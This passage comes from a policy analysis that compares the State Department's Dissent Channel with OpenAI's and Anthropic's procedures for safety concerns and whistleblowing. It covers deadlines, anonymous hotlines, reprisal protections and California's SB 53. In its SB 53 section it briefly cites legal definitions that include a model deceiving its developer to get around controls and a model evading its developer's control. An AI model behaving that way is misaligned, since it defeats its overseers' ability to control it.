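But the blank entries matter to the Dissent Channel because the 1998 text of 2 FAM 070 cites a paragraph in that chapter as the source of the Open Forum chair's duty to monitor the channel. In the chapter's 2025 edition, that paragraph number belongs to the Office of Hostage Affairs, and the Open Forum's entry, now at a different number, describes no duties. The 1998 text also doesn't name a substitute for the chair. If the post fell vacant, the Policy Planning Staff would have to send replies without the required clearance or hold them back, and the dissenter would probably not know which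 had happened.

### OpenAI's deadlines apply to misconduct

OpenAI's January 2026 policy has two processes, and the company commits to very different things in each. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and sends the report to an investigation team, which gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator takes the findings to the appropriate manager, and they agree on the outcome and any discipline.

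The reporter should get an update within 30 days of reporting, "absent extenuating circumstances", and OpenAI will tell her when it has resolved the matter. For complaints such as harassment or retaliation, somebody may contact her again 30 to 45 days after the case closes. OpenAI may also notify the Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough.

The process for AI Safety Concerns sets no such time limits. Compliance tracks the concern, reviews it with subject experts and helps to ensure "timely consideration". Its two main options are then to conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, or to escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

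Compliance decides whether to escalate a concern. A researcher who thinks a model is about to be released with inadequate safeguards can't require Compliance to send her argument to the board committee or to a particular executive. OpenAI promises to tell her when the review is over. It also warns that staff won't always be satisfied with the result, because safety concerns "can be subject to good faith disagreements".

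OpenAI doesn't count this review as a formal investigation, which is reasonable for a disagreement, since there may be no misconduct to investigate. It is harder to justify for noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. Someone who reports a colleague for falsifying an expense claim can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. Those deadlines don't apply to a report that the company missed a step in its main safety framework, unless Compliance decides that the breach was intentional and treats it as misconduct.

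AIWI lists the new time limits among the major improvements in the 2026 edition of the policy. They are a major improvement on the 2024 edition, under which feedback was entirely discretionary. But AIWI's assessment presents them as general commitments, even though they don't apply to the category of report that AIWI was set up to encourage.

One advantage of OpenAI's approach to safety concerns is that Compliance has to find out who is making the decision and whether they have enough information, and to inform people where necessary. If an executive approved a release without knowing about a failed test, this could get the result to the person who needs it. The State Department sends copies of dissent messages to the same few officials whatever the subject, and some of them may have nothing to do with the decision. But if the OpenAI executive already knows about the test and has decided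 to go ahead, Compliance can close the review without anybody having to explain why the researcher is wrong.

Volume probably accounts for some of the difference. The Dissent Channel receives a handful of messages a year, whereas OpenAI's process is open to far more people and covers far more subjects, including biased outputs and weak data governance. If every such concern went to the chief executive, he would be much less likely to read any of them. A company could avoid this by guaranteeing delivery only for a narrower class of concern, such as severe risks from a model close to release, but OpenAI hasn't done so.

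### Anthropic's board hears about reports every quarter

Anthropic's noncompliance procedure used to depend largely on one executive. Under the December 2025 edition, as AIWI described it that month, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president instead.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required the company to let staff choose who receives a report. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is one option, and another must be an executive the RSO does not manage. If a report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

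| | December 2025 edition | RSP clause since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipient | The RSO | The RSO or another recipient, including an executive who does not report to the RSO |
| Recipient if the report is about the RSO | The president | At least one board member |
| Informal inquiries | No separate pathway | A pathway, introduced by the February edition of the reporting policy |

Employees can now take complaints to someone other than the RSO, which is an improvement because the RSO has other jobs that could conflict with hearing them. The RSO approves decisions about developing and deploying models, interprets the RSP, and addresses reports that the company has broken it. An employee might easily be reporting a decision that the RSO approved based on the RSO's own interpretation of the policy.

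The new wording may change less for reports about the RSO than it appears to. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director, so the company could comply by continuing to send those reports to her. The wording also requires only that "at least one" recipient be a board member. It doesn't expressly bar the RSO from being another recipient, although reading it to allow that would be perverse.

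Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if a report is substantiated, and to document the report and its findings. The State Department has no such duty to act on dissent. Anthropic can make this promise because its procedure covers only breaches of a written policy, and a company that has established that it broke its own rule has little excuse for not correcting the problem. If the State Department made a similar promise to dissenters, any employee with a strong opinion could overrule the people responsible for the decision.

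The RSP doesn't set a specific deadline for any of this or guarantee the reporter an acknowledgement or an explanation of the outcome. California law requires monthly updates for some reporters.

Anthropic commits to quarterly updates to the board about reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". If the updates covered only substantiated reports, an executive who wrongly dismissed a report would also be keeping it from the directors. Under the current wording, the directors should at least learn that somebody complained. The clause doesn't specify how much detail they must receive, though, and an update that gave the number of reports and a line on each outcome would seem to satisfy it. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly instead of waiting for the next quarterly update.

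About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the RSP's main procedural commitments, which should include those described above. The December edition of the reporting policy also committed the company to checking compliance through ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier company to make such a commitment publicly, but noted that it had no details of what the company would measure.

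Anthropic added a pathway for informal inquiries in February, but its duties to investigate, document and update the board apply to reports. An employee who asks a colleague on the safety team whether something looks like a violation is making an inquiry, so those duties presumably don't apply. That makes it easier to ask, and most such questions probably deserve a quick answer more than an investigation. But an employee who gets a vague reassurance needs to know that she still hasn't reported anything.

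#### Disagreement at Anthropic

An Anthropic employee who disagrees with a decision but doesn't allege a breach has fewer assurances about who will read her argument. In its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists the anonymous channel for RSP violations, an emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of its services, and a "general concern sharing forum" for suggesting safety improvements, which seems the natural place for her argument. In its description of the forum, Anthropic doesn't name anyone who has to read or reply to posts.

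Her concern is more certain to reach the company's leaders if Anthropic has asked her to comment on a draft Risk Report, because it must pass such comments to the chief executive and the RSO, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is the closest either company comes to the Dissent Channel's guaranteed copies. It is arguably better in one respect, because the comments reach people who can overrule the chief executive.

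The board will usually see her comments only after the executives have decided, except on the reports that it must approve itself.

Fewer employees may now be able to base an objection on full information. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises the unredacted version to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to the rest. Anthropic's reason is that, as the company grows, some information is sensitive enough to need tighter control. That may well be right, but an engineer who sees only the redacted version could be arguing about a risk without knowing the most important facts.

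### The same concern on the same day

Suppose that on Monday 1 June 2026 three people object that their employers are about to act without properly examining the danger. A diplomat writes through the Dissent Channel about an arms sale. An engineer at OpenAI reports that a model is due for release without a required safety test. An engineer at Anthropic reports the same about a model there and argues that skipping the test breaches the RSP.

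The table shows what each of them could count on if everyone followed the written rules. The dates allow for the two federal holidays that fall in the period.

| Date | Dissent Channel | OpenAI: Misconduct | OpenAI: AI Safety Concern | Anthropic: RSP report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June (2 working days) | Policy Planning has acknowledged the message, and five senior officials have copies | OpenAI aims to have acknowledged the report | Compliance has the concern | The recipient she chose has the report |
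| 15 July (30 working days) | A substantive reply may have arrived | She should have had an update by 1 July | Compliance should have involved subject experts, but no date applies | An investigation should have begun "promptly" |
| 26 August (60 working days) | A substantive reply should normally have arrived, cleared by the Open Forum chair | No further deadline, unless the case has closed | No further reader is certain | The board may still not have heard |

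The last entry for Anthropic is based on the timing of the board's quarterly updates. If the board had received one just before 1 June, the next might not be due until about 1 September, four working days after the diplomat's reply. The board would hear sooner if the company substantiated the report and found a material safety risk.

The diplomat's advantage is smaller if we count only the people who are sure to have read the concern. The Secretary of State receives a copy on the first day, but only the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum chair have duties that require reading it. The OpenAI engineer can be sure that Compliance and some subject experts have read the concern, while the Anthropic engineer can be sure of this for one recipient and whoever investigates.

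Unlike either engineer, the diplomat gets a written answer to her argument, and whoever writes it must have it cleared. Even a negative answer is useful, because it commits the department to reasons that she and others can later compare with events.

Sixty working days is a long time to wait when a decision is imminent. Berndt and Holzer say that some Dissent Channel messages ask senior leaders to reconsider a decision before the department takes final action on it. But none of 2 FAM 070, OpenAI's policy and the RSP requires the organisation to wait while it considers a concern. The arms sale could go through on 2 June, the day before the acknowledgement was due, and a company could release a model just as quickly. For an urgent objection, prompt delivery to someone with the power to stop the decision matters more than a thorough reply in August, and the Dissent Channel is much better at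 prompt delivery than the other two.

### When the answer is no

AIWI found that OpenAI's 2026 policy gives no information about appeals and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. It also found no separate process for misconduct that involves senior leaders, and no commitment to report regularly to the board on how staff use the system. OpenAI does check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, which partly addresses the gap on senior leaders, but it doesn't explain who takes over if the company's top leaders have the conflict.

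AIWI also said it was unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal team, human resources and the executives. OpenAI describes Compliance as an "impartial function" only in its appendix for the European Union, for the purposes of EU whistleblower law.

AIWI's January assessment includes no response from OpenAI to these findings. The company's recorded comment, that a revision was already under way, was about the 2024 edition. AIWI described its findings as preliminary and said it would ask OpenAI about practices that may exist without appearing in the policy. Compliance quite possibly escalates serious disagreements routinely, but an employee deciding whether to report can't know that from the document. AIWI expects some well-informed insiders will therefore avoid the channel, particularly if their concern involves senior leadership or a catastrophic risk.

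AIWI had less to report on Anthropic. Its December 2025 article was a first reaction that put off judging the policy's quality until Anthropic clarified how the policy related to its other procedures. Since then, Anthropic has let reporters choose a recipient, which is useful before they submit a report. If that recipient finds nothing wrong, the RSP doesn't give the reporter a right to a second opinion from another, though the quarterly update means the finding should at least reach the board.

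The State Department offers no appeal from a Dissent Channel reply either. This matters less there because the channel is itself a kind of appeal. Dissenters have normally lost the argument with their colleagues and superiors before they write, and their messages go straight to the top of the department. Nobody in the department outranks the Secretary, so nobody there could hear a further appeal. At OpenAI, two or three levels remain above Compliance, and the policy gives employees no right to reach any of them.

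## Anonymous reports and confidential reports

A diplomat's dissent message to the top of the State Department is confidential, meaning that the people who receive it know who wrote it but must not pass the name on. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic can report a concern anonymously, so that even the people who receive the report don't know who wrote it.

### The name on a dissent message

In the U.S. Department of State's 1998 rule on its dissent channel, the sample telegram begins with the author's name and post, and the sample memorandum has the author's name and office in the "From" line. The rule doesn't expressly ban unsigned messages, but the Policy Planning Staff would struggle to process one because they couldn't check that the author was eligible to use the channel and wouldn't know where to send the reply.

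In return for the author's name, the department promises to protect it. Nobody may share the author's identity or the contents of the message outside the official distribution. An official who breaks this rule can face a reprimand, suspension or dismissal, as well as civil penalties and, in rare cases, criminal ones. Ambassadors must protect the source and contents of any dissent sent from their embassies. A message may lose its confidentiality if the author doesn't label it properly.

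These rules should keep her name from most of her colleagues, but not from the officials she is most likely to be criticising. The Secretary and the other standard recipients see who wrote the message. Any other officials the director of Policy Planning asks to help with the reply may see it too, because the rule has no procedure for removing her name first. If she thinks the Under Secretary for Political Affairs has made a serious mistake, she has to say so to that official under her own name.

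Messages can stay secret long after the people who sent them have left the department. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the channel's retired files remain classified, and the older messages the department released in 2018 were all at least 35 years old. Secrecy also makes the channel hard to study. The Congressional Research Service found it difficult even to track how many messages the department had received.

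### How a third-party hotline works

Anthropic takes anonymous reports through a tool from NAVEX, an outside vendor, according to AIWI. NAVEX's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how a report travels through its EthicsPoint system:

1. The employee writes her report on the vendor's website, or phones an interviewer who types it in.
2. She receives a random number, called a report key, and chooses a password. She can leave out her name.
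3. The vendor makes the report available to the people at her company who evaluate reports of that type.
4. Those people post questions in the system. She logs in with the key and password to read and answer them.

The company sees her text and her answers, but not who holds the login. NAVEX says it keeps no connection logs with IP addresses (numbers that can help trace a device), so it has nothing to link her computer to the report. If she is worried, it suggests using a computer outside work. NAVEX says many people do this, and cites the fact that fewer than 12% of reports arrive during business hours. That figure shows only when people report, not where they are.

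An anonymous reporter who loses her key or password has to file a new report and mention the old one, because the vendor can't restore her access without some way of knowing who she is.

An Anthropic employee has described in a public online discussion how he would use the company's reporting process. His account dates from before Anthropic published its reporting policy, when Sam McCandlish was the Responsible Scaling Officer. The employee had forgotten the exact name of the process but found it in the company's list of internal shortcut links. The link led to a two-page policy, which linked to the vendor's form. Anyone with the link could open the form, so he could have reported from his own device or after leaving Anthropic. He would have written his concern, perhaps attached documents, and kept a random password for later messages. He reached the text box but didn't submit anything.

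He also said that in practice he would just post in the relevant Slack channel, as colleagues occasionally did when they wanted to check something. This suggests that the normal channels worked well in his experience, but an employee willing to describe the process in public is probably not the kind who most needs a hotline.

Of the three main ways Anthropic's employees can report safety concerns, the company describes only one as anonymous, the channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The vendor's assurances cover only reports made through its tool. If an employee emails the Responsible Scaling Officer instead, the officer can see the sender's address, so the message is at best confidential.

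OpenAI says that if someone reports anonymously through its hotline, the Integrity Line, "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Metadata would include the time of a message and the device it came from. The hotline's web address is outside OpenAI's domain, which suggests that a vendor hosts it. OpenAI's claim is narrower than NAVEX's, because NAVEX says that the connection logs don't exist, whereas OpenAI's statement could be true even if its vendor kept such logs and refused to share them.

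When people give their names, OpenAI promises to share what they provide only with a limited number of people who need to know it. There are exceptions in some countries. In South Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment, and in the United Arab Emirates it may have to tell the authorities who made a report.

When the Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies in July 2025, xAI answered that its policy did not provide for anonymous reporting. OpenAI chose the strongest of the four answer options, which combined technical protection for anonymous reports with confidentiality for named ones.

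### How a report can identify its author

The contents of an anonymous report can identify its author, even if the hotline itself is perfect. NAVEX warns people not to mention the colleague who sits next to them or their 33 years at the company. Technical details can be just as revealing.

Suppose an engineer reports anonymously that her company plans to release a model despite a bad test result. She cites the result, which only eight people have seen. If none of them has passed it on, a reader with no other clue has a one in eight chance of guessing who she is. To show that managers knew about the result, she adds that they discussed it at a meeting. Three of the eight people attended, so the reader's chance rises to one in three. If one of those three argued against the release there, the reader will probably assume that person wrote the report.

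All the procedures compared here advise trying normal channels first. An engineer who does so has already told her colleagues what she thinks, which can help a reader identify her as the source of a later anonymous report. The reader could also guess wrong and blame someone who never reported anything.

She could leave out the meeting, but OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. An investigator could also reasonably ask how she knows that managers saw the result, and an honest answer might identify her.

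For someone reporting anonymously, pointing to records is often safer than describing what she witnessed. If she writes that the log for a required test has no entry before the release date, an investigator can check the log without knowing who noticed the gap. She is also harder to identify when many people have access to the same information. For example, at least 200 employees should have seen Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports, so relying only on facts in one of them would make her harder to single out.

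The Anthropic employee acknowledged that some reports could have come from only one person, and he didn't think the company could do much about that beyond its promises not to retaliate.

A company can at least forbid staff to try to identify anonymous reporters, as OpenAI did in its October 2024 policy for reports made through the Integrity Line. The January 2026 policy doesn't contain that ban. OpenAI instead says it can't access the metadata and will respect a request for anonymity. It may still forbid such searches elsewhere, but dropping the ban from this policy was a step backwards, because a manager could identify a reporter without metadata, for example by working out who attended a meeting.

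OpenAI promises staff in the European Union that it won't disclose a reporter's identity, or information that could reveal it, beyond authorised personnel unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. This restricts what authorised personnel can pass on, but it doesn't stop them from guessing who made a report.

The people handling a report may also need help from subject experts who could guess who made it, since those experts may be the reporter's closest colleagues. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that those handling a report could consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards, with case details shielded where necessary. Shielding details helps if the experts can judge the concern without the identifying ones, which won't always be possible.

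### What "verifiably anonymous" would require

In the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked companies to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with boards, regulators and an independent organisation, but they didn't define the phrase. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, later wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the process should work without requiring employees to trust the company. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and can keep an embarrassing concern quiet.

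By that standard, the assurances from OpenAI and NAVEX aren't enough, even if every word is true. An employee can check that a form opens on her own device without a company login. She can't inspect the vendor's servers or see what her employer does with the report. Somebody with access would have to examine at least four things:

- whether the vendor really keeps no identifying records, including for phone calls
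- whether the contract bars the company from asking for such records and the vendor from supplying them
- whether the company's own networks and laptops record who visits the reporting form
- whether anyone who handled past reports tried to work out who wrote them.

The contract matters because assurances differ between customers. In a version of the EthicsPoint questions and answers posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the vendor, NAVEX, says it is contractually committed not to pursue a reporter's identity. NAVEX's more general version has the same passage about connection logs but omits that commitment. Anthropic's contract may well include it, but the company's staff can't assume it does.

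The company's own systems are probably a greater risk to anonymity than the vendor's. The Anthropic employee found the form by searching internal links, and OpenAI's policy includes an internal shortcut to its hotline. If either company logs who follows those links, it could compare the log with the time a report arrived. An employee could avoid this by opening the vendor's site from home, but only if she knew the address and thought of the problem in advance.

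An outside auditor could check all four points and publish a conclusion without revealing any reports. In the most convincing test, staff volunteers would file dummy reports and the company's security team would try to identify who filed them. Regulators could run the same test if they had the necessary powers. Anthropic has promised external reviews of its reporting policy, which could include a similar test.

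Publishing figures would be easier but wouldn't settle the question. AIWI treats the share of anonymous reports as a sign of how much staff trust the system, but a high share could mean either that they trust the hotline or that they don't trust their managers.

### What a name adds and what it costs

The recipient of an unsigned report can't take its author's standing into account. If an officer who has spent three years in a country signs a report saying that an arms sale will start a war there, the Secretary has a reason to take her seriously before weighing her argument. An unsigned claim that a model's safeguards are too weak could come from the engineer who built them or from someone who misread a slide. If anyone with the link can open the form, the recipient can't be sure the author works for the company.

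This matters more for dissent, where the reader may need to know what experience the writer is drawing on, than for a noncompliance report, which an investigator can check against the records. The State Department's requirement that dissenters give their names therefore suits a channel for disagreement, while Anthropic's anonymous option suits a procedure for reporting noncompliance. OpenAI accepts both kinds of concern anonymously, although it says safety concerns need a lot of context.

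Anonymity also slows questioning. According to Georgia Tech's *Taking a Closer Look at EthicsPoint* (2018), investigators can reach an anonymous EthicsPoint user only by posting notes in the system, and she has to check back for them. A conversation that would take ten minutes by phone could take a week, and the company may have released the model by then. OpenAI can use the Integrity Line to invite an anonymous reporter to a meeting, but she decides whether to go.

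Another disadvantage of reporting anonymously has become smaller. In 2024 OpenAI mentioned feedback only for people who gave their names, but it now promises to tell anonymous reporters too when a safety review is over.

An employee who criticizes an AI company under her own name can lose her job and a great deal of money. In October 2026, three former members of OpenAI's safety staff alleged that the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, colleagues who watched the dispute have a reason to leave their names off a report.

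Company staff probably need anonymity more than diplomats do, even when anonymity weakens their argument. The best compromise may be to report anonymously at first and give a name once the recipient has shown that they take the concern seriously. Employees can't regain anonymity after giving it up, so it makes sense for anyone in doubt to start with the hotline.

### Signing together

Several people can also sign the same message, which gives it more weight than an unsigned report and makes it harder for an employer to punish any one of them. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the roughly 250 signers of the 1970 statement on Cambodia kept their jobs but came under intense pressure to keep quiet. In 2017, staff sent a mass-signed message through the Dissent Channel itself.

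Joint signature works best in a large organisation when the decision is widely known. Thousands of State Department employees could have an informed opinion about Cambodia, and signing didn't reveal a secret known to only a few. In a team of ten that tests an unreleased model, only those ten may know the facts. If four sign, their manager knows who objects and can make a fair guess about what the other six think. It is also much easier for a company to dismiss four people than it was for the State Department to dismiss 250.

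Collecting signatures is risky because anyone who sees a draft can show it to a manager or, as happened with the Cambodia letter, leak it to the press. On a small team, fewer people can leak the draft, but a manager who hears about it early can quickly find out who wrote it.

Thirteen current and former AI company staff signed the Right to Warn letter, and six withheld their names, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. Of the seven named signers, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a frontier company. The named signers gave the letter credibility, and the anonymous ones indicated that people inside OpenAI shared the concern, although readers had to trust that they were real employees. The six could stay anonymous because the letter asked for general rights and disclosed no secrets. Only eight people could have signed a letter about the bad test result, and their manager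 would have had a list of them.

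## Protection from reprisal and whether it can be enforced

The State Department, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise that employees won't be punished for using their procedures properly. If someone does punish an employee, she needs an investigator to find out what happened and a legal remedy, such as an order giving back her job or her lost pay. The State Department offers diplomats all of this, though the remedy is slow and doesn't cover some of the people who could harm them. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have the promise and an internal investigation, but for a remedy they depend mainly on a California law that took effect in January 2026.

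### What a diplomat can do about reprisal

Under the 1998 edition of 2 FAM 070, the U.S. Department of State forbids penalizing people for using the Dissent Channel or discouraging them from using it. The Congressional Research Service (2017) still described people who write dissent messages as expressly protected from any penalty or reprisal.

The most specific protection concerns evaluation reports, which largely determine whether a Foreign Service officer is promoted. A supervisor may not criticize an officer for having dissented or base a poor rating on the judgments in her message. If she wrote that an arms sale would start a war, he can't cite that as a sign of weak judgment, even if he never mentions the Dissent Channel. He can still leave out praise he would otherwise have given her, and she would struggle to prove it.

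An officer who thinks somebody has punished her for dissenting can complain to the Inspector General, with a copy to the director of Policy Planning. The two offices consult. If the complaint warrants it, the Inspector General investigates and recommends action to senior officials. Anyone who retaliates faces the same discipline as someone who reveals a dissenter's name, up to dismissal.

The Inspector General can only recommend discipline, so the offender's colleagues may make the final decision. The office is also only partly independent. Federal law protects its investigations from interference by the department, but the President can remove the Inspector General, as Donald Trump did with Steve Linick in May 2020.

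An officer can also file a grievance if a supervisor criticizes her dissent in an evaluation. If the grievance isn't resolved, it can go to the Foreign Service Grievance Board, which Congress set up outside the department's chain of command. This process is the closest thing in the system to a legal remedy, since the board can order the department to correct an officer's file or reinstate her with back pay, and a court can review the board's decision.

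Enforcing protection from reprisal can take years. In *The Case for Reforming State's Discipline Procedures*, published by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, a Foreign Service officer describes a dispute over a security clearance and disciplinary charges that lasted nearly five years before the grievance board fully exonerated the officer. The case wasn't about reprisal for dissent, but a dissenter with a grievance would go to the same board.

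The Whistleblower Protection Act, the general law for federal whistleblowers, is less useful to a dissenter. It covers disclosures of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and serious dangers to the public, among other things. It excludes disagreement with a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes that the decision involves one of these. An officer who only thinks a policy is foolish therefore relies on the department's own rule, which a later Secretary could rewrite because it rests on the Secretary's power to manage the department.

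### How those protections worked in practice

Archer Blood endorsed the Dhaka telegram in April 1971, six weeks after the State Department told officers they could dissent without fear of penalty. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had him recalled, although he had expected to return to Dhaka for another tour. He went to work in the department's personnel office. He stayed in the Foreign Service until 1982 but never became an ambassador.

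The 1971 rule promised Blood protection but named no investigator and no remedy. The 1998 rule would have helped him only a little. He could have complained to the Inspector General, but the men who wanted him gone worked at the White House, where the department has no power to discipline anyone. Because diplomats change posts often, the department could also have easily disguised a punitive transfer by saying it needed him in Washington.

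The later system worked better in Dublin. In 1994, four career diplomats at the US embassy sent a dissent questioning Ambassador Jean Kennedy Smith's support for giving a visa to Gerry Adams, the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. Smith gave damaging appraisals to two of the diplomats and excluded them from embassy functions relevant to their jobs. The Inspector General's office investigated for about a year and found "inescapable evidence" that she had retaliated. In 1996, Secretary of State Warren Christopher reprimanded her. She remained ambassador until 1998.

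The Dublin case had two features that a dissenter can't count on. Smith put her criticism of the dissenters in writing, so investigators had documents to examine. She also worked for the State Department, so the Secretary could reprimand her.

In January 2017, about a thousand State Department employees signed a dissent against Trump's order restricting travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that they should "either get with the program or they can go". He didn't dismiss anyone, but he implied that the White House might like them to leave. If an ambassador had said this to his staff, it would almost certainly have been the discouragement that 2 FAM 070 forbids. But Spicer didn't work for the department, and its Inspector General couldn't discipline him.

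In 2025 and 2026, Politico and HuffPost reported fear among State Department staff and promotion criteria based on "fidelity". Fidelity could mean carrying out a policy faithfully after losing the argument about it, which most dissenters already do. But a promotion panel that takes it to mean agreement could pass over a dissenter without mentioning her message. The ban in 2 FAM 070 covers what goes into an evaluation report, so she might have no negative comment to complain about.

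*Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels at six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that many employees feared retaliation and that some said they had faced it. Other employees had used the channels and reported no retaliation. Fear doesn't prove that reprisals happen, but even mistaken fear can keep employees from raising concerns.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

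OpenAI's January 2026 policy defines retaliation as any adverse action against someone for using the policy, or any action meant to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. This includes dismissal, demotion and harassment, as well as subtler actions such as deliberately isolating someone. The policy also protects people who help a colleague report, take part in an investigation or refuse to participate in misconduct.

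The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An exception like this is necessary, because otherwise nobody could criticise the work of an employee who had once raised a concern. But a manager who wanted to punish her would probably do it through a performance review. The State Department limits that risk by banning particular content from evaluations, but OpenAI's policy has no equivalent ban.

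OpenAI's test for good faith is fairly generous. An employee needs a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". She doesn't have to be right, and for a safety concern she doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI treats a concern as bad faith if she knows it is false or misleading. This leaves a small gap, because an employee who sincerely believes something that OpenAI considers unreasonable doesn't meet the test for protection, even though she hasn't lied.

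Retaliation counts as misconduct under OpenAI's policy, so an employee can report it through any of the usual routes, including the hotline. One of OpenAI's own teams investigates, and the appropriate manager helps decide the outcome. The policy provides no outside investigator and, as AIWI found, no appeal.

Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to protect staff who report noncompliance, but it doesn't define retaliation or good faith there and leaves the detail to its separate reporting policy. AIWI noted that Anthropic wrote the December 2025 edition specifically for employees and board members, but that it also seems to cover research partners and evaluation organisations. This matters because California's new law doesn't protect outside evaluators.

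An employee could report reprisal as another breach of the RSP, so the quarterly update to Anthropic's board should include her complaint. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that its directors will hear about every complaint of retaliation. Anthropic's promise is narrower, though, because the RSP clause protects only reports of noncompliance. A researcher who says the rules are too weak would need another policy to protect her.

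#### Why the promise may not bind the company

An employer that breaks a promise not to retaliate may owe the employee nothing in court. California law presumes that a job without a fixed term is at will, and employers commonly have new staff sign an agreement confirming this. An employee could argue that a written anti-retaliation policy became part of her contract. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court accepted that an employer's policies can sometimes become contract terms, but noted that courts have generally let a signed at-will agreement override an implied promise.

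An engineer could also sue for wrongful dismissal if the company fired her for a reason that violates public policy, such as refusing to break the law. Courts require that public policy to come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation, which excludes a company's scaling policy. So the claim may help an engineer who reported a crime but probably not one who thought a lawful release was dangerous.

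Equity makes the risk much greater. The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements concerned vested equity, which people had already earned. An employee receives unvested equity only if she stays. Suppose an engineer has a grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years, and the company dismisses her after 18 months. She keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million. She might recover some of this by winning a lawsuit, but she would have to wait, and the company could dispute the shares' value.

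A manager could use this without dismissing her, for example by recommending a smaller grant next year, which would look like ordinary performance management.

### What California law adds

The whistleblower provisions of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, give some AI company staff protection from reprisal that they can enforce in court. The law applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

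LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. The count may have missed some companies because it relies on what outsiders know about their computing use. Anthropic has prepared compliance documents for the Act, which suggests it considers itself covered.

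#### Who can report what

The strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, one such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court could read the definition more narrowly and include only the safety team or even part of it.

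A covered employee can report violations of the Act. These include some breaches of a company's own rules, because large developers must follow the safety framework that they publish under the Act. The employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

The second kind matters most for dissent. A researcher might think a release is lawful and complies with company policy but could still help someone make a biological weapon. If she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial, SB 53 protects her from reprisal for saying so. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects diplomats' disagreement only in cases of comparable danger.

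The threshold is high. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
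- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A researcher can rarely calculate how many people a new model might harm, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter reporting. It also points out that the definition excludes any cyberattack directed by a human, however large, and could exclude a model that threatens hundreds of people in separate incidents.

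Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The table applies to employees who have reasonable cause for their belief and report to someone the law recognises.

| What she reports | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company made a false statement about its safety framework, in breach of SB 53 | Protected | Protected under the general law | Not protected |
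| A lawful release creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe | Protected | Not clearly protected | Not protected |
| A lawful release could seriously injure 20 people | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

An earlier version of the bill included contractors in its whistleblower protections, but they were later removed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. LawAI considers this a serious gap, since AI companies use contractors for safety testing and sometimes for management. A contractor who had worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she was really an employee.

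The law protects a covered employee who reports a concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Reports made inside the company can therefore be protected, but only if they go to one of these people. A complaint to a colleague on another team may not count.

#### The internal process

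Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires each large developer to provide a reasonable process through which covered employees can report anonymously. It also imposes two duties that go beyond what the companies' published policies promise for safety concerns. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the reporter has accused.

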